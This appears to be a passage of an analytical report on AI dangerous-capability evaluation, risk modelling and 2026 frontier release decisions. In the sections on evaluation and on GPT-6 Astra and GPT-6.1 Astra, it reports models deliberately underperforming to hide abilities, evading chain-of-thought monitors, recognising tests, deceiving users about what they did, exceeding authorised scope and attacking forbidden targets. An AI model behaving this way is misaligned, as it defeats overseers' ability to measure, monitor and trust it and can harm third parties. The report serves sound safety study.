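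Suppose there is a 10% chance that a dangerous model would deliberately fail every task. In the example with 0 of 20, the chance that the model is dangerous then rises from 1.7% to 14%. The developer can't fix this by adding tasks, because a model that holds back on 20 may well hold back on 200. A dangerous model would still fail every task at least 10% of the time, however many tasks there are.

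A reference model helps only if it behaves like the model under test. As Kaur notes, if the reference model tries its best and the new one doesn't, the testers will overestimate how reliably their methods reveal a dangerous ability. The developer then needs other evidence, such as results after further training intended to bring out the ability.

### Saturated and contaminated tests

A test is saturated when models do so well that it no longer separates a strong model from a stronger one. METR's time-horizon tasks were nearly saturated in early 2026. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

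The problem was a shortage of long tasks. METR (2026) had increased the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but it had measured how long humans took on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

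Saturation removes the evidence that could rule a capability out. If a developer had set a threshold at 40 hours, the interval for Opus 4.6 would have been consistent with a model far below it or well above it. Developers can also lose the option of ruling out an advanced ability by showing that a model fails easier tasks. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a model that couldn't do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours was clearly unable to automate AI research. Once a model could do those tasks, Anthropic had to test for the more advanced ability directly.

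If every new model gets an inconclusive result, a rule that treats "not ruled out" as "crossed" will apply the same safeguards to all of them. That is still cautious, but the test no longer affects the decision, and safety then depends entirely on the safeguards.

A test is contaminated when its questions or answers have appeared in a model's training data. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* raises the possibility that the public questions in FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, are contaminated for newer models. The paper used only 12 of those problems, so a few memorized answers could have changed the result noticeably.

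In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a model that has memorised the answers will usually look more dangerous than it is. But this contamination can also hide danger. Developers often compare a new model with one they have already released, and the Frontier Model Forum says a consistently lower score can support the conclusion that the new model is safe enough. If the older model had memorised part of the test, its score is too high, and a new model with greater real ability could score lower. Refusal tests can also mislead, because a model may have learned to refuse the published prompts but still answer the same requests in different words.

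### A complete rule, written before the test

An AI developer could put all these choices into a plan for a single evaluation, much as a device maker writes a plan for one product. The rule below is for an invented model and a threshold for finding and exploiting unknown software flaws.

| Part of the rule | What the developer writes down |
|---|---|
| Metric | The share of programs for which the model produces a working attack in at least one of ten attempts. An automatic check decides whether the attack works. |
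| Elicitation effort | Testers remove the model's training to refuse. A team of five spends four weeks, with a stated computing budget, improving prompts and tools on 40 practice programs. The same methods must work on at least half of those programs with a reference model known to have the ability. |
| Sample | 100 programs, which someone outside the team draws at random from a private pool. No two share code, and none has appeared in public. |
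| Bound | The exact one-sided 95% upper bound on the share solved. |
| Margin | Experts judge that 10% would be dangerous. The upper bound must be below 5%. |
| Action | If the model solves 0 or 1 programs, the developer keeps its ordinary safeguards. If it solves 2 or more, the developer adds the stronger safeguards before release. If it solves 16 or more, the developer also tests for the next threshold. |

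The pass mark follows from the other numbers. One success in 100 gives an upper bound of 4.7%, and two give 6.2%. At 16 successes, the 95% lower bound rises above 10%, so the developer has shown that the model is over the threshold. The rule counts programs, not attempts, so ten failures on the same program count as one result.

The margin allows for errors that the statistics don't cover, such as testers missing better methods that attackers find. The factor of two is a judgment, as it was for heart valves. A developer that trusts its elicitation less should choose a larger margin.

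With 100 programs, the rule produces many false alarms. A model that can solve only 1% of such programs would solve two or more about 26% of the time and get safeguards it didn't need. With 200 programs, the developer could allow four successes and still have an upper bound below 5%, and the false alarm rate would fall to about 5%. The developer can therefore decide whether extra testing is worth doing to avoid unnecessary safeguards. The 100-program test would need 1,000 runs, about as many as METR carries out for one time-horizon evaluation. METR says these runs should take about a day but usually take at least one to two weeks, because equipment fails and tasks need repair.

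Those repairs are a weak point in any rule of this kind. If staff can decide that a task was broken after seeing the score, they can remove an inconvenient success. The plan should name someone who makes these decisions without knowing how they affect the result. It should also limit retesting. A model that can solve 5% of the programs has about a 4% chance of passing a single test, but about a 17% chance of passing at least once if the developer can draw new programs and test it five times.

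The requirement for a reference model is the hardest to meet, because the first model with a new ability has no predecessor to serve as one. The developer could ask human experts to attack the same programs. Their success would show that the tasks are possible, but not that the testers' methods can bring the ability out of a model, so the developer would have good reason to widen the margin.

Publishing the result in full would take little more than a table. Kaur proposes one that includes the number of independent trials and successes, the correlation between repeated runs, and the reference model's results. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about frontier models, Kaur found only one result reported with exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials.

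## From a capability to an estimate of harm

Suppose a test shows that a model can write working attacks for 15% of a set of programs with unknown flaws. To judge whether that is too dangerous, the developer has to estimate what would happen if it released the model. A risk model splits the path from ability to harm into steps and assigns a number to each. Most companies' safety frameworks leave this estimate informal.

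### A risk model for one kind of cyberattack

Every number in this example is invented. In the attack, criminals break into a company's network through an unknown software flaw and demand a ransom.

| Input | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Criminal groups that carry out this kind of attack | 1,000 |
| Share that would try to use the model | 20% |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 |
| Chance that safeguards stop the model from helping with an attempt | 90% |
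| Chance of success without the model | 1% |
| Chance of success with the model | 4% |
| Damage per successful attack | $5 million |

The groups that try to use the model make 2,000 attempts a year (1,000 × 20% × 10). The safeguards fail in 200 of these, and the model then raises the chance of success by 3 percentage points. The result is six additional successful attacks a year, which cause $30 million in damage:

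additional harm = attempts × share that get past safeguards × increase in chance of success × damage per success

Without the model, the same groups would succeed 20 times a year and cause $100 million in damage. The developer subtracts this baseline because that damage would occur anyway.

The formula assumes that the model doesn't change the number of attempts. But the model might also attract 100 new groups, which give up if the safeguards stop them. They would make 100 attempts with the model's help, succeed in four, and cause another $20 million in harm. Testing the model alone can't show how many new groups it would attract.

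The developer also has to choose a unit for expressing risk, as a pump maker does when it expresses risk per infusion or per pump. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that harm can be very unlikely in any one interaction with an AI system but likely at least once in a year. For example, if one conversation in 10 billion led to serious harm, a model that held a billion conversations a day would cause about 36 such harms a year.

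### How two uncertain inputs change the answer

The developer may know the model's test score fairly precisely but have little idea how many attempts criminals will make or how often the safeguards will work. The table below shows the additional damage per year for different values of these two inputs, with the rest of the example unchanged.

| Attempts per year | Safeguards stop 99% | Safeguards stop 90% | Safeguards stop none |
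|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | $0.3 million | $3 million | $30 million |
| 2,000 | $3 million | $30 million | $300 million |
| 20,000 | $30 million | $300 million | $3 billion |

The highest figure is 10,000 times the lowest, although the model's ability is the same in every cell. The last column could become realistic if someone published a trick for getting past the safeguards.

News of the trick could also encourage more criminals to try. If the top-left and bottom-right cells are equally likely, the expected damage is about $1.5 billion a year. A developer that averaged each input separately and multiplied the averages would get $765 million, about half the correct figure.

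*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found that most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, usually without good reason. The assumption gets harder to check as a model grows, because any two inputs might be linked. Five inputs form ten pairs, and ten inputs form 45.

### Working backwards from a limit on harm

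A developer can also run the calculation in reverse to turn a risk threshold into a capability threshold, as Koessler and colleagues recommend.

Suppose the company accepts at most $20 million a year in additional expected damage from this kind of attack. With 2,000 attempts, safeguards that stop 90% of them, and $5 million in damage per success, the model must not raise the chance of success by more than 2 percentage points. The company then asks experts which test score corresponds to that increase. If they judge that a model able to attack 10% of the test programs would raise criminals' chance of success by 2 percentage points, the capability threshold is 10%.

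With 20,000 attempts, the model could raise the chance of success by only 0.2 points. If the increase is proportional to the test score, the threshold falls to 1%, and the developer would need at least 299 programs with no successes to show that a model was below it. A guess about how many attempts criminals make therefore also affects how much testing the developer has to do.

The same equation gives a target for safeguards. The model in the example raises the chance of success by 3 percentage points, so at 2,000 attempts a year it stays within the $20 million limit only if safeguards stop at least 93.3% of those attempts.

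In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried a similar calculation for real models. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divided this among ten types of attack and estimated how much a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would add to each. They calculated that such a model would add $67.9 billion a year if the general public could use it over the internet. To keep the added cost below $1 billion a year, the developer would have to reduce effective access to about 1.5% of that level.

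The 1.5% target is clear, but the researchers acknowledge that most of the numbers behind it are their own guesses. About 73% of the additional harm comes from phishing and other common crimes, though without them it would still be about $18 billion. The calculation also leaves out any help AI gives to defenders. The $1 billion limit comes from a California law that applies it to single incidents, but the researchers compare it with a yearly total made up mostly of much smaller crimes.

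Anterola and colleagues also proposed a capability threshold, but they did not derive it from the dollar figures. They would require stronger safeguards once a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network within a fixed computing budget. No model had done so before 2026, when GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten runs and Mythos Preview in six of ten. They require the lower confidence bound on the success rate to be above zero, which is meant to keep a single lucky run from meeting the threshold. It does not, because the exact bound they use is above zero after any success. For one success in ten runs, it is about 0.25%.

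### Asking experts for the missing numbers

To work backwards, a developer has to know how a test score translates into an attacker's chance of success. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) noted that no cybersecurity benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) linked particular scores to concrete threats, such as a model running a ransomware attack by itself.

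SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has tried to link capability to harm by asking experts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents risk models for nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each necessary step, such as getting into the network and then moving from one computer to another.

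For ransomware attacks on small companies, the researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each of several benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty, the experts estimated what the inputs to the risk model would be if attackers had an AI that could solve it. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They then discussed their reasons and answered again. A computer repeatedly drew values from each expert's ranges and multiplied them, which produced a range of possible totals.

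The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about chances of success. This is partly because quantities, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the tasks got harder, so the estimates were least certain for the most capable models. Some answers also suggest that the questions were difficult. One expert's estimate for AI-assisted attackers was a third of the figure without AI, and another expert gave the same estimate of one input for every task.

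The researchers lacked the resources to repeat this for every scenario, so for the other eight they had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts. They could compare its estimates with those of human experts only for the ransomware scenario. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but some of its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts expected a much larger increase in total risk than the model did, sometimes by more than a factor of ten.

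AI available in 2025 appeared to raise the modelled risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The apparent decreases in the other two may be partly an artefact of the AI estimator, which often gave narrower ranges than the original data and so lowered the averages. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

The researchers also assumed that attackers had full use of the AI, with no safeguards. Device makers do something similar when they set an unknown probability to 1. The assumption is cautious, but it means the results can't show whether a particular developer's safeguards are good enough. The researchers suggest adding another factor for the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards.

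Estimates tied to a benchmark can also go out of date quickly. In late 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the tasks in Cybench, one of the two benchmarks in the study. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues had ruled out Cybench for their own risk model because the top score was about 93%.

Asking experts about the harm directly is quicker. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts how likely a wide range of AI risks were to cause different levels of harm over five years. The survey covers far more risks than a detailed model can, but it has no specific input that a developer could revise after a new test result.

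### Measuring how much a model helps people

Trials that compare people with and without a model's help, which researchers call uplift studies, can replace one of the guesses with a measurement.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet.

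Four people with the models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five without them (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 10 percentage points worse with the models to 7 points better. A 10-point improvement is therefore unlikely for these models and participants, but the trial can't rule out a smaller improvement that would still matter.

Some results suggested that the models helped. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the group with models reached the step. The researchers also pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

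By then, leading models outperformed experts on some biology benchmarks. A developer that relied on those scores would probably have overestimated how much the models helped novices in a laboratory. Participants had trouble getting accurate details from the models, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. But the models dated from mid-2025, and newer ones may help much more.

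Tests on a computer are easier to organise. For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), researchers recruited ten people without a scientific or technical background for written and multiple-choice tasks, and 47 people with such a background for programming tasks. Such a study can measure whether models help novices find and use information, but not whether the novices could do the physical work.

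### From an uplift study to a risk

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, calculated what a much worse trial result would imply. In this hypothetical case, AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a certain class of virus from 1% to 11%, and also helps them plan an attack. Righetti started with the number of people in each of three groups, then estimated how many have the skills, would avoid being stopped, and would try, how often an attack would cause an epidemic, and how many people would die.

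The annual chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1.0%. This increase adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, which Righetti values at about $100 billion.

The trial result alone doesn't account for most of that increase. Expected deaths start at about 2,000 a year and stay below 10,000 if only the graduates' laboratory success rate rises to 10%. Righetti also assumed that AI would help more experienced biologists, and that more graduates would try if they were more likely to succeed. No trial can ethically measure how many people would try, but the estimate multiplies that number by their chance of success. If one graduate in a million tried each year, expected deaths would stay below 33,000 at the original laboratory success rate but exceed 100,000 at a rate of 10%.

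Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records, recommended by the Forecasting Research Institute, reviewed the model and made their own estimates. Their median estimate of the annual chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, and expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000 a year. This is fairly close to Righetti's result, but the reviewers had already read a draft of Righetti's reasoning, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Their uncertainty also grew with each step of the model, from a range of about one order of magnitude for the number of capable people to two for the chance of an epidemic and three for the number of deaths.

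### What device makers can count

Device makers have better data for many of these inputs. A pump maker can run thousands of test infusions, examine returned pumps and count complaints from hospitals. The first criteria for heart valves were based on 45,000 valve-years of experience. Device data have gaps too, such as the pump faults labelled "unknown", but a maker can usually investigate the next failure and correct its estimate.

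AI developers often can't measure the baseline. The FBI received reports of $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime in 2024, about a thirtieth of the $500 billion global estimate that Anterola and colleagues used. Part of the gap exists because the FBI counts only reported losses, but much of it reflects how little anyone knows about the total. Murray and colleagues note that victims may hide attacks to protect their reputations and that attackers rarely publish their failures, which are needed to calculate a success rate.

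It is also hard to tell what AI contributed to an attack. According to Jackson and colleagues, the usual databases of software vulnerabilities don't record whether AI was involved. As more attackers adopt AI, fewer attacks without it will be available for comparison, and researchers may have to rely on trials with volunteers.

Even a long record with no events provides little evidence about the probability of the rarest disasters. If 50 years pass without a particular kind of attack, the 95% upper bound on its annual probability is still about 6%, roughly 40 times Righetti's baseline estimate. Anterola and colleagues tried to apply their method to biological weapons and concluded that the evidence was too limited to support a numerical threshold.

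### Are the numbers falsely precise?

Critics can argue that a figure like $30 million looks like a measurement when it is mostly a product of guesses. An executive may remember the figure and forget the range around it. Koessler and colleagues also warn that risk thresholds may give companies an incentive to produce low estimates, which would be easy to do. In the ransomware example, each of six inputs could be halved (the number of groups, the share that try, the attempts per group, the share that get past safeguards, the increase in success and the damage). Each change by itself might look reasonable, but together they would make the result 64 times smaller, reducing $30 million to less than $0.5 million.

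The usual reply is that a company deciding to release a model relies on an estimate of harm even if it doesn't state one. Koessler and colleagues point out that any company releasing a model accepts some level of risk, such as a 0.01% increase in the chance that someone acquires a biological weapon. In the ransomware example, a company that thinks it should accept at most $20 million a year in harm, and releases the model, is assuming that its safeguards will stop at least 93.3% of attempts, whether or not it reports that figure.

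*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) adds that people can learn from a numerical prediction that turns out to be wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and damage does not increase, they can look for the mistake, whereas a prediction of "significant" harm is hard to disprove. This advantage is limited in practice because records of the damage vary so much between sources that only large errors would be obvious.

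The reply is a good reason to write the estimates down, but not to let a single figure decide the release. Koessler and colleagues similarly recommend that risk estimates inform decisions without determining them. A developer can instead use the whole range of estimates. If every plausible combination of inputs gives an estimate below the developer's limit, the lack of precision doesn't matter. If some give estimates above it, the developer can see what it needs to find out. For instance, with safeguards that stop 99% of attempts, the model in the ransomware example meets the $20 million limit at 2,000 attempts a year but not at 20,000. The developer could study how many attempts to expect, or give access to fewer people.

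It should also decide beforehand whether the limit applies to the average estimate or to a more cautious one. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* notes that using the upper bound deliberately overestimates an uncertain risk, while using the lower bound avoids unnecessary requirements.

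## How three release decisions were made in 2026

Three decisions from the second half of 2026 show how far frontier developers follow such a procedure. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, after finding that the model had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattack. Later that month it shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. On 30 November, Anthropic announced a six-week delay. A device reviewer would ask four questions about each decision: what criterion the company had beforehand, what the evidence was, who decided, and what the company published.

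### GPT-6 Astra: 27 days from warning to release

OpenAI had its capability criterion in writing before it tested Astra. A model is Critical for cyberattack if it can do either of two things:

- find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, and build working attacks of every severity level from them, without human help;
- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

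On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including during training. The pause was partial, but OpenAI began it before establishing that the model was Critical, which is when its framework required a halt.

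OpenAI also stopped some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, in which its models broke into another company's systems. On 18 August, it described the rules it now applied to training and testing. If an alert suggests that a model has violated a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI also said it required "stronger evidence of aligned behavior" throughout training, but did not specify how strong that evidence had to be. It restarted a large training run on 28 August.

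On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra met the Critical threshold and, in the same announcement, concluded that the model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It released the model two days later. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations got access first, and that paying ChatGPT users and outside developers would follow "in the coming days". OpenAI kept the most advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers, much as a device maker might narrow a product's intended use.

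### Did the evidence show that Astra was Critical?

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. This result is one of the least useful for judging whether Astra reached the threshold, because the threshold concerns flaws that nobody has found yet, while ExploitBench gives the model a description of each flaw and the patch that fixed it.

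OpenAI also warned in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the score may be too high because Astra had probably learned about some old flaws during training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw being tested, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. Astra also got full marks at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried, so the test can't measure any further improvement.

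OpenAI therefore built a newer version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ends. Astra took full control of the program much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while producing far less output. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws, which is closer to what the threshold describes than the score is.

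Other tests also showed large improvements:

| Test | Task | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how a program functions without seeing its source code, in up to four attempts | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench | Exploit flaws, nearly all previously unknown, in software similar to parts of OpenAI's internal systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
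| CyScenarioBench | Complete long attacks with many steps | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

OpenAI's most relevant evidence came from a test by its own security experts. They gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of the core of an operating system, and asked it to find and exploit unknown flaws. The experts supervised the model for safety but could not give it any ideas. Astra broke through the browser's protections after 29 hours, but the experts found that this copy lacked some of the defences in the public version. Astra needed another 12 hours to break through the public version. It took full control of the operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user account.

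These assessments match the first part of the threshold well, but the threshold requires success in "many" systems and the experts tested two. Irregular, the outside security company that ran the last two tests in the table, used Astra to help find previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. Those seven failures are weak evidence of inability because, if the challenges were independent, a model with a 35% chance of solving each one would still fail all seven about one time in 20.

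A device reviewer would probably accept OpenAI's finding. A company that wanted to avoid the Critical rating could have pointed to Irregular's results and argued about what "many" and "hardened" mean. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading and published the contrary evidence alongside its own.

### What level did the safeguards have to reach?

OpenAI identified two ways that Astra could cause severe cyber harm, and the safeguards had to deal with both. A person could misuse the model, or the model could take harmful action that nobody had authorised.

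OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick a model into giving forbidden help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card later gave 95% confidence intervals of 88.4% to 94.4% for Astra and 53.9% to 64.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so chance can't explain the difference. The choice of prompts can explain some of it, because OpenAI's attacking models wrote them specifically to trick GPT models, including earlier ones. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training, to check that Astra had not simply learned to resist one attacker.

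Astra refused between 94.7% and 98.3% of requests in four other categories on the card, two for biology and two for violence. Its refusals were therefore least reliable for cyberattack, the only area in which OpenAI had rated it Critical.

Neither the announcement nor the system card includes a minimum refusal rate for Astra. OpenAI's framework calls for staff to set a target for each safeguard, so one may exist in the company's internal Safeguards Report. But outsiders can't tell whether 91.5% met a target easily, met it narrowly or had no target to meet.

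For one multiple-choice test of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, the same system card gives OpenAI's indicative threshold of 80%, based on the answers experts most often gave. Astra scored 63.3%, partly because it refused many questions. OpenAI counted every refusal as correct in case Astra could have answered those questions, and this raised the score to 90%. Astra exceeded the thresholds on three of the four tests of this kind, so OpenAI treated it as High for biology. Readers can dispute the 80% threshold or the treatment of refusals because the card reports both.

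OpenAI said it kept the full Safeguards Report private because some of its contents could help attackers. This justifies withholding details of how a safeguard works, but it is a less convincing reason to withhold pass marks, since an attacker would learn little from knowing that OpenAI required a refusal rate of, say, 90%.

### Safer than its predecessor?

OpenAI based much of its case for the safeguards on comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol. This resembles the 510(k) route for medical devices, but such comparisons are harder to interpret when the new product is also much more powerful.

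In the refusal test, 41% of requests got past GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% got past Astra, nearly a fivefold reduction. Assuming attackers make the same number of attempts with each model and the remaining safeguards stop the same share, Astra adds less harm than Sol only if each request that gets through does less than about five times as much damage. If damage rose in proportion to the number of challenges solved, the risk would be lower with Astra based on FrontierCyber, where it solved 2.5 times as many as Sol, but higher based on Sandbox Bench, where it solved ten times as many. Neither ratio measures success in real attacks, so the refusal rates alone are not enough to determine whether Astra is safer.

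OpenAI also uses separate classifiers to check for dangerous requests and answers, and it applies stricter refusal rules to accounts it considers high-risk. Four outside companies tried to get past the whole system and found no method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. OpenAI's own searches found new methods, and the company added protections against them. These tests are much better evidence than a refusal rate because they covered the safeguards together and the testers could adapt. OpenAI also named three kinds of catastrophe it wanted to prevent, such as major attacks on infrastructure, but the system card gives no estimate of their probability with or without Astra.

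The case for release also included a benefit to defenders, who decide which flaws to fix first partly by demonstrating which ones are exploitable. With the access settings that OpenAI offers to approved defenders, Astra completed 92% of tasks requiring such a demonstration, compared with 2.4% under the ordinary settings. OpenAI published much more about this benefit than about the remaining harm that the benefit has to outweigh.

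### When the model itself might cause the harm

Astra also did better in OpenAI's tests of unauthorised behaviour. In one test, the company gave models extremely difficult hacking tasks and planted an easier but forbidden target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff, a monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of its predecessor's for serious misbehaviour.

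Outside testers found less reassuring results. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly forbade it. The institute was unsure how far these results apply to real systems, because Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated.

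Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, observed little misbehaviour by Astra. But in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the reasoning effort, Astra's reasoning included a statement that it was being tested. Apollo had only three days for its tests and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

Astra was also harder to monitor. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, which works less well if the model can control what it writes there. In passages of similar length, Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test and hide that it was doing so, the monitors usually failed to detect it. OpenAI argued that release was still justified because Astra was more likely than its predecessor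 to respect restrictions. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on behavioural tests that Astra may have recognised as tests.

OpenAI promised not to accept a further loss of monitorability "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models behave well in unfamiliar situations. It did not say what the limit was. This was a good time to set a number, since the company already measures monitorability and had not yet released the next model.

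### Who approved GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on the internal Safeguards Report, and the company's leadership decided the safeguards were sufficient. No outside body had to approve the release. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the government of its plan to delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

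OpenAI published a great deal, including results that weakened its case. It also corrected the system card after release, adding a warning on 9 September that seeing no failures in a test does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

A device reviewer could use much of this material but would probably send the application back, asking how high each safeguard score had to be, when OpenAI decided that, and how much harm might remain after all the safeguards. OpenAI may have good answers. It delayed a valuable product, restricted access and ran monitoring that it estimated used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. These steps suggest that it took the risk seriously, but a reviewer would still need the answers.

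### GPT-6.1 Astra: a bar without a published height

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back.

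*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarised a more detailed Wall Street Journal report. Jain told the Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the Journal did not identify. The model fell short on staying within its authorised scope and accurately telling users what it had done.

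OpenAI's published capability thresholds did not govern this decision, because none of them specifies how much deception is too much. Its safeguards requirement was relevant, because OpenAI had said that a model with Astra's cyber abilities must meet a very high standard of alignment, and a model that ignores the limits of its task could fail to meet it. But OpenAI had not published a score for judging whether a model met that standard.

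OpenAI staff may still have applied a private limit. The company had introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before internal use, so it clearly has some rules of this kind. The public can establish that OpenAI made a judgment, but not whether staff used a private limit to make it.

Jain's explanation suggests a possible rule that a new model must not be worse than the previous one, but OpenAI did not apply such a rule in every case. GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI released it because it thought better behaviour made up for the loss. GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour had got worse, so OpenAI could not make the same argument. The two decisions are consistent if OpenAI cares more about how a model behaves than about how easily it can monitor the model, but others could hold OpenAI to that priority only if the company stated it.

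A rule of this kind also needs a margin. If a new model is exactly as safe as the old one, and OpenAI compares them on five independent tests with some random variation, the new model has an even chance of scoring worse on each test. It will therefore score worse on two or more about 81% of the time. "Worse on two evaluations" could mean a serious decline or ordinary noise, depending on the number of tests and the size of the differences. OpenAI's staff presumably knew both, and the company was unlikely to abandon a major release over noise.

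Experts welcomed the decision but had little evidence to judge it by. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford noted that OpenAI had not publicly defined "scope" and "authorisation", and called for a way to find out how the company makes such decisions. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and thought it odd that anyone would debate withholding it. Baronchelli also noted that the available information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

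A device reviewer would not object to the outcome, because a maker can abandon a product at any time and needs much less evidence to do so than to put it on sale. OpenAI also made the decision shortly before a planned launch and a day before its annual developer conference, when the pressure to go ahead must have been considerable. The missing criterion will matter more when OpenAI wants to release a repaired version. Unless people outside the company know how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short, they can't check that its replacement does well enough or that OpenAI has not lowered its standard.

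### Anthropic's six-week delay

In August, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were solid enough to continue at its existing pace, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Kanchwala reported that by September, Anthropic's leaders were urging AI companies to slow the development of new models, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the proposal. On 30 November, Anthropic announced its own six-week delay.

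Anthropic's policy does not specify tests in advance, so outsiders could not have predicted the delay from a test result. This does not make the delay arbitrary, because a developer that discovers an unexpected problem should stop even if no rule requires it.

But a period of six weeks is not a criterion for release. A device maker that finds a fault in a pump holds the pump until a repair passes a specified test, whether that takes two weeks or ten. OpenAI did something similar in August when it reviewed its paused research activities individually and resumed each one only after deciding it was safe.

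A fixed period lets customers and staff plan, and it gives outsiders a date on which to ask what has changed. Six weeks may also be a realistic estimate of how long the necessary work will take. But if the company treats the estimate as a deadline, it could release a model on the promised day with the work unfinished.

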